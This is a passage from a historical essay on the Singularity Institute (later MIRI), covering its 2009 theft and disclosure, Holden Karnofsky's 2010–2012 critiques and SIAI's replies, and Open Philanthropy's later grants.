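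The theft therefore gave SIAI an obvious entry for a "Mistakes" page eight months before multifoliaterose proposed one. His post did not mention the theft, and many LessWrong readers seem to have learned of it only when Reinhart went through the returns. SIAI had disclosed it, but in places where prospective donors were unlikely to look.

Some comments under Reinhart's examination discussed what SIAI had done since. Board members could now monitor the bank accounts online and reviewed the transactions every month. The board had changed, and now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. SIAI had pressed criminal charges to deter others from trying the same thing. In 2011 the case was still in court, and SIAI had recovered little of the money. One commenter wanted to see the police report and the contractor's contract, and worried that SIAI was "suppressing information simply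 because it is embarrassing".

The theft came up again in 2012, after Karnofsky published his critique of SIAI. Muehlhauser wrote that thefts of this size were less rare than they looked because many charities kept quiet about them. He knew of one that had lost more and told nobody, because it expected donors to punish it for the theft and give it no credit for reporting it. He thought donors would probably treat SIAI the same way.

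A board member replied that the board had discussed this risk and reported the theft anyway. It did not want secrets that someone could expose, and felt it owed its donors honesty. The board member had also read that people who embezzle from non-profits typically move from one organization to the next until one accepts the embarrassment and prosecutes.

The board had less choice about disclosing the loss than this suggests. KQED's *Local nonprofits on list of organizations hit by theft fraud* explains that since 2008 American non-profits have had to report any "significant diversion" of assets on Form 990. For a small organisation, the threshold is 5% of its yearly receipts or of its assets, whichever is lower, and SIAI's loss was far above that. The prosecution and Vassar's message to supporters are therefore better evidence of openness than the entry on the return. Still, Muehlhauser was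 right that such losses were not rare. KQED listed nearly 50 non-profits in its area that had reported misappropriated funds, including the San Francisco Ballet. Non-profits that did not report their losses would not appear on the list.

### Audits and the reward for openness

A LessWrong user discussed the theft with a friend studying accounting and finance. The user said the friend first asked whether an outside accountant audited SIAI's statements. None did, and the friend said he would never donate to an organisation without an audit. Muehlhauser answered that an outside accountant already prepared SIAI's tax returns, but that SIAI would have to hire a bookkeeper to put its records in order before anyone could audit them. He believed most charities of its size did without an audit because of the cost. He invited donors to reserve gifts for an audit and promised to spend them on nothing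 else. Yudkowsky added that audits were not expected until donations reached $2 million a year, and that SIAI had recently passed an examination by the tax authorities.

The friend objected to weak financial controls, which he learned about through the disclosure, so his reaction does not prove that donors punish honesty. Reinhart learned of the same theft and decided to give more. Willey expected receipts for 2010 to be higher than for 2009, so there was no obvious collapse in support. The expected rise is weak evidence too, because most of the money came from a few large donors who may have known SIAI well enough to be reassured privately. Nobody can count the people who read about the theft and decided not to give.

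GiveWell had tried to change this incentive by offering one star to any charity that shared honest evidence of its own failures, but the offer ended when the star ratings did. By 2012, Muehlhauser suspected that detailed explanations could lose SIAI support. He thought that people mostly gave because they felt warmly towards an organisation, and that every further statement gave them something else to disagree with. One reader answered that SIAI could hardly withhold explanations from its donors while trying to teach the public to think more clearly.

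## Karnofsky's critique of 2012 and what followed

Karnofsky first wrote about SIAI for GiveWell's readers by the end of June 2010, weeks before the first of multifoliaterose's four posts. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of how to manage them. But he did not think SIAI was a strong opportunity for donors to do good. His knowledge of the subject came from reading two blogs and talking to Vassar, so he planned to attend the Summit and learn more.

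In August, a reader called Paul Crowley asked in the comments on the post whether even the best charity for people now alive could compete with one that slightly reduced existential risk. Another reader, Ian Turner, answered that it could if the second charity's work was ineffective, since a charity trying to prevent the end of the world might bring it about. Karnofsky replied on 27 August, six days after multifoliaterose's fourth post. He agreed with Crowley "if taken literally", but saw an enormous gap between that and the conclusion that donors should support the charities working on existential risk. He was not convinced that any project he had heard of would do more for humanity's survival than ordinary good works, which at least add to the world's resources and skills.

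Karnofsky was also bothered that the arguments for these projects would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out. He thought that projects with tangible results in the short or medium term were "inherently more accountable" and more likely to succeed, because their founders could learn from the results if they were wrong.

### Pascal's mugging

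Karnofsky added that supporting the projects he had discussed would mean falling for Pascal's mugging. Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Karnofsky as a grant-maker, replied with the example of voting. In some American swing states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Voting on those odds does not mean falling for Pascal's mugging, and if the result significantly affects 10 million people, a few minutes at the polling station may be worthwhile.

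Beckstead then applied the same odds to extinction. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, counting only the seven billion people then alive. A 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that cut therefore reduces the risk by one in a billion and saves seven expected lives. He thought it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could do this much, but admitted that he couldn't show it. He also admitted that a voter can count on millions of others to vote, whereas few people work on existential risk.

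Karnofsky answered that he wasn't objecting to low probabilities. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had confidence in the numbers. He used "mugging" to mean a case where he had no sense of the probability, except that it seemed very low, but the stakes were so large that action seemed required anyway. Beckstead replied that people can often set a minimum for a probability they can't estimate. He didn't know how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but he would say at least one in a thousand. Karnofsky said he could not comfortably put SIAI's chance of success above any threshold, even one far too small to write out in full.

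That is hard to accept, because no one knows enough about a small charity to be sure that a group of able people will fail to that degree. But Beckstead's minimum doesn't settle the matter either, since it is much easier to set a minimum for the chance of a catastrophe than for the chance that a particular charity prevents it. A donor also has to subtract the chance that the charity makes things worse, as Turner had pointed out.

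In January 2012, a reader asked Karnofsky whether his position had changed. He replied that he still endorsed everything in the original post. He wrote that SIAI's representatives had by then implied that they could use more money, but had shown no interest in spelling out how.

### "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. GiveWell had recently started GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of giving opportunity, so it could no longer say that SIAI was outside its scope. GiveWell as a whole supported the decision not to recommend SIAI, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

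Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if SIAI built a superhuman AI with goals it believed to be Friendly and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He thought SIAI had ignored a safer possibility, "tool" AI, in which a very powerful AI might give advice without acting on it. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route, and the user decides whether to drive it. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant to the AI that people actually built. He concluded that SIAI's work would probably have no effect on the risk of extinction, but that if it had one, it would increase the risk.

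The second half of the critique, headed "Is SI the kind of organization we want to bet on?", was a new kind of assessment for GiveWell, which normally judged whether a charity's programme had worked before. SIAI's mission had no precedent, so Karnofsky had to judge the people, and he worried that this would look mean-spirited. He made six objections.

Karnofsky first criticized SIAI's arguments. He had read a very large proportion of what SIAI had published and never found a clear answer to his technical objections. Since raising awareness of AI risk was one of SIAI's main goals, he took its failure to argue clearly as a sign of limited competence.

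Karnofsky also objected that SIAI lacked impressive endorsements, which he thought it should have been able to win if its claims were so important and it argued them well. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement from either agreeing with SIAI's specific views, and their talks at the Summit suggested that they disagreed. The objection was somewhat overstated, because it left out Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SIAI's staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas, had found none, and had become a donor. Karnofsky had also published a long dialogue with Tallinn (GiveWell, 2011), which he cited repeatedly in the critique.

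Karnofsky's next criticism was what he called SIAI's resistance to feedback loops. SIAI had still not tested itself by aiming for the kind of achievements he had asked about in 2011. It now had a strategic plan and published monthly updates, which he welcomed, but the only targets he could find in them were basic ones, such as a new website, or vague ones, such as publishing more papers. He also thought SIAI put little effort into engaging with people who disagreed with it.

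His fourth objection was that SIAI's staff and supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with nearly all of them, but he didn't think they showed unusual rationality, just as enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player wouldn't show that their author could play. He wanted to see successful businesses, major awards or clear innovations. He feared that overconfidence led SIAI to blame other people's irrationality when they rejected its arguments, to hire people who already shared its assumptions, and to trust its untested theories too much.

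He then pointed to a mismatch between SIAI's goals and its activities. SIAI wanted to develop a theory of Friendly AI, or the AI itself, yet its core staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and other work, and Yudkowsky was writing popular books. If the real purpose was to make people more rational so that they would later support the mission, he argued, it mattered even more whether SIAI was good at rationality. His last objection concerned the 2009 theft, which he considered a major failure of hiring or financial controls that SIAI had never adequately explained in public.

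Karnofsky also praised the sincerity of SIAI's people and the high value they placed on being right, and he had a generally positive impression of the new leadership. But he would have been extremely wary of funding an organisation with these weaknesses even if he had fully accepted its mission and known of nobody else pursuing it.

Karnofsky concluded that, given SIAI's finances at the time, withholding money was probably better for SIAI's mission than donating. He didn't oppose all funding for SIAI, but thought the case for some was stronger than the case for as much as it had. He suggested that donors committed to the cause could use a donor-advised fund with "existential risk" in its name, so that organisations would know the money was there. He thought the incentive this created was reason enough to withhold donations, even without his fear that SIAI's approach was dangerous.

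### What had changed since 2010

Much of this resembles multifoliaterose's post. Both critics believed that an organisation without outside feedback tends to go wrong, wanted people outside SIAI's circle to vouch for it, and recommended a donor-advised fund partly to put pressure on SIAI. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because multifoliaterose had taken his standards from GiveWell, and Karnofsky thanked him, under his real name, Jonah Sinick, for reviewing a draft of the critique. Amodei and Beckstead had also reviewed it.

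The charge of opacity, however, had almost disappeared. Karnofsky used only information that SIAI had made public, and he found plenty. Apart from the theft, he mostly complained that what SIAI had published was unconvincing. He objected to a lack of accountability, since SIAI had set itself no demanding test that it could visibly fail.

Karnofsky also had better grounds for his pessimism. Multifoliaterose had told donors to assume the worst about any charity that wasn't transparent, which would count against thousands of charities. After about two years of discussions with SIAI's staff and supporters, Karnofsky argued that SIAI's plan in particular would fail. He had also shown a draft to Muehlhauser, whereas multifoliaterose had shown his to nobody at SIAI.

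Finally, Karnofsky said what might change his mind. Statements from Thiel and Kurzweil endorsing the importance of Friendliness theory would shift his view somewhat, as would more impressive achievements. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies authorised by SIAI. This partly answered Yudkowsky's 2010 complaint that a critic could always demand slightly more, but Karnofsky still hadn't said how much would be enough. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor whose doubts about safety proofs Karnofsky had quoted, asked him to describe an organisation that would pass. Dai also asked for an estimate, missing from the 2010 argument too, of the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if SIAI's donors put their money into funds instead.

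### SIAI's replies

Before the critique appeared, Muehlhauser read a draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered by SIAI in clear writing. Karnofsky included this response at the top of the critique and counted it in SIAI's favour.

In a comment under the critique, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since he and Helm joined the staff in September 2011. SIAI now had a working donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and records of what its main projects cost. It expected to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He said this brought SIAI only to a "basic" level of organisation. When he started as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

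Yudkowsky argued that the improvements could never have happened if donors had waited to see them before giving. Muehlhauser disagreed, writing that most of the improvements had cost very little and came straight from a beginner's guide to running non-profits. He thought the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality". Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that donations had kept it going long enough to find and employ someone who could.

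This exchange is the best evidence on whether withholding money would have helped SIAI, and it supports both sides. SIAI had not learned to manage itself well despite years of donations, but if most donors had held back, it might not have survived long enough for Muehlhauser to reform it. The reforms also began before Karnofsky published his critique, so the critique didn't start them.

Muehlhauser's longer reply made a positive case for donating. He repeated SIAI's argument for putting AI ahead of other existential risks, and added that SIAI, unlike a university institute such as FHI, could hire people with unusual backgrounds and attract supporters through the Sequences, the Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. SIAI had concentrated on attracting supporters because it lacked the few million dollars a year and the exceptional mathematicians that a research team would need. He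 thought reforming SIAI would be easier than building up the same donors, staff and experience from nothing.

On the individual objections, he agreed that SIAI lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He also agreed that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, but thought rationality was only a weak predictor of worldly success. He thought commercial inventions would mostly distract SIAI from its mission. He doubted at first that donor-advised funds would follow donors' wishes, but withdrew the point after looking into it.

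In a separate reply about tool AI, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that only gave advice would have hidden dangers too, and that people would need the same expertise to make it safe. He added that SIAI wasn't negligent for failing to discuss this solution, because so many researchers had proposed so many different ones. AI agents are now in wide use, which bears out Muehlhauser's warning that people would have strong incentives to build them even if tools were safer.

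The replies authorised by SIAI came to fewer than 14,000 of the 50,000 words Karnofsky had offered to read, and they did not persuade him. He noticed that several of his criticisms were weaker if SIAI's mission was to reduce AI risk by whatever means seemed best. But a mission that broad requires donors to trust the people, who therefore need to be more impressive than those at an organisation with a narrow mission, which can promise specific results that donors can check. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the fan fiction and the Summit, but did not think they were enough. He also compared SIAI with every charity seeking donations, while Muehlhauser compared it mainly with others working on existential risk. A donor who already considered AI the most important cause could reasonably prefer Muehlhauser's comparison, but would still have to ask whether SIAI did any good.

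### Open Philanthropy's grants

SIAI changed its name to MIRI in 2013 and made technical research its main activity. Karnofsky became executive director of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell Labs and is now called Coefficient Giving. He left it in April 2024.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He had once guessed that experts had good reasons for their lack of concern but hadn't bothered to state them, and he had thought the distinction between tools and agents was likely one of those reasons. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers and saw how they received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he listed a second change that mattered for MIRI, a revised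 view of how important metrics and feedback loops were compared with other signs of a promising project. In 2012, he had called the lack of such loops one of the main obstacles to a non-profit's success.

On the day the blog post appeared, MIRI (2016) announced a grant of $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, its largest grant to that date. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the award to August. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but decided against it because Karnofsky and his colleagues still had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

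To judge that work, Open Philanthropy assessed five recent results that MIRI had submitted as among its best, with help from four technical advisers, including Amodei. Seven professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Another staff member, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Most reviewers found the results "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although one paper earned strong praise. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers also thought the research especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

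MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they lacked the time for a long enough discussion. If that was right, their verdict was weak evidence about the research, and MIRI's work was extremely hard for any outsider to check, including experts whom a donor had paid to try. Open Philanthropy noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, and it gave its own uncertainty as one reason for making a grant at all. It also cited MIRI's early work in explaining how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, and the chance that supporting MIRI would bring more researchers into the field.

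Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Multifoliaterose had made almost the same criticism in his first post, with much less evidence. But MIRI could now say what it would do with more money. Its executive director, Nate Soares, said that $3 million to $4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, along with other staff.

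The next grant came sooner than planned and was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records $3.75 million over three years, awarded in October 2017 and intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was that a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of one MIRI result, on how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Most of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a more robust case that the research might be extremely valuable. Karnofsky had asked for impressive endorsements in 2012, and one such endorsement had now helped MIRI win a grant. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, so other donors could not check the reviewer's standing for themselves.

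In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would start keeping new research private unless it decided to release it, partly because it feared that some results might help others build dangerous AI. SIAI's staff had raised the same worry with Karnofsky in 2011. The new policy made it much harder for donors to judge MIRI by its results. Karnofsky had written his critique entirely from public information, but an outsider attempting the same in 2019 would have missed much of MIRI's main work.

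Open Philanthropy continued to fund MIRI despite the policy. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another $2,652,500 in February 2019, this time on the advice of a committee for supporting effective altruism. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In 2020 it recommended a further $7,703,750. This brought its general support for MIRI to about $14.6 million, nearly thirty times SIAI's annual spending when multifoliaterose advised donors to wait.
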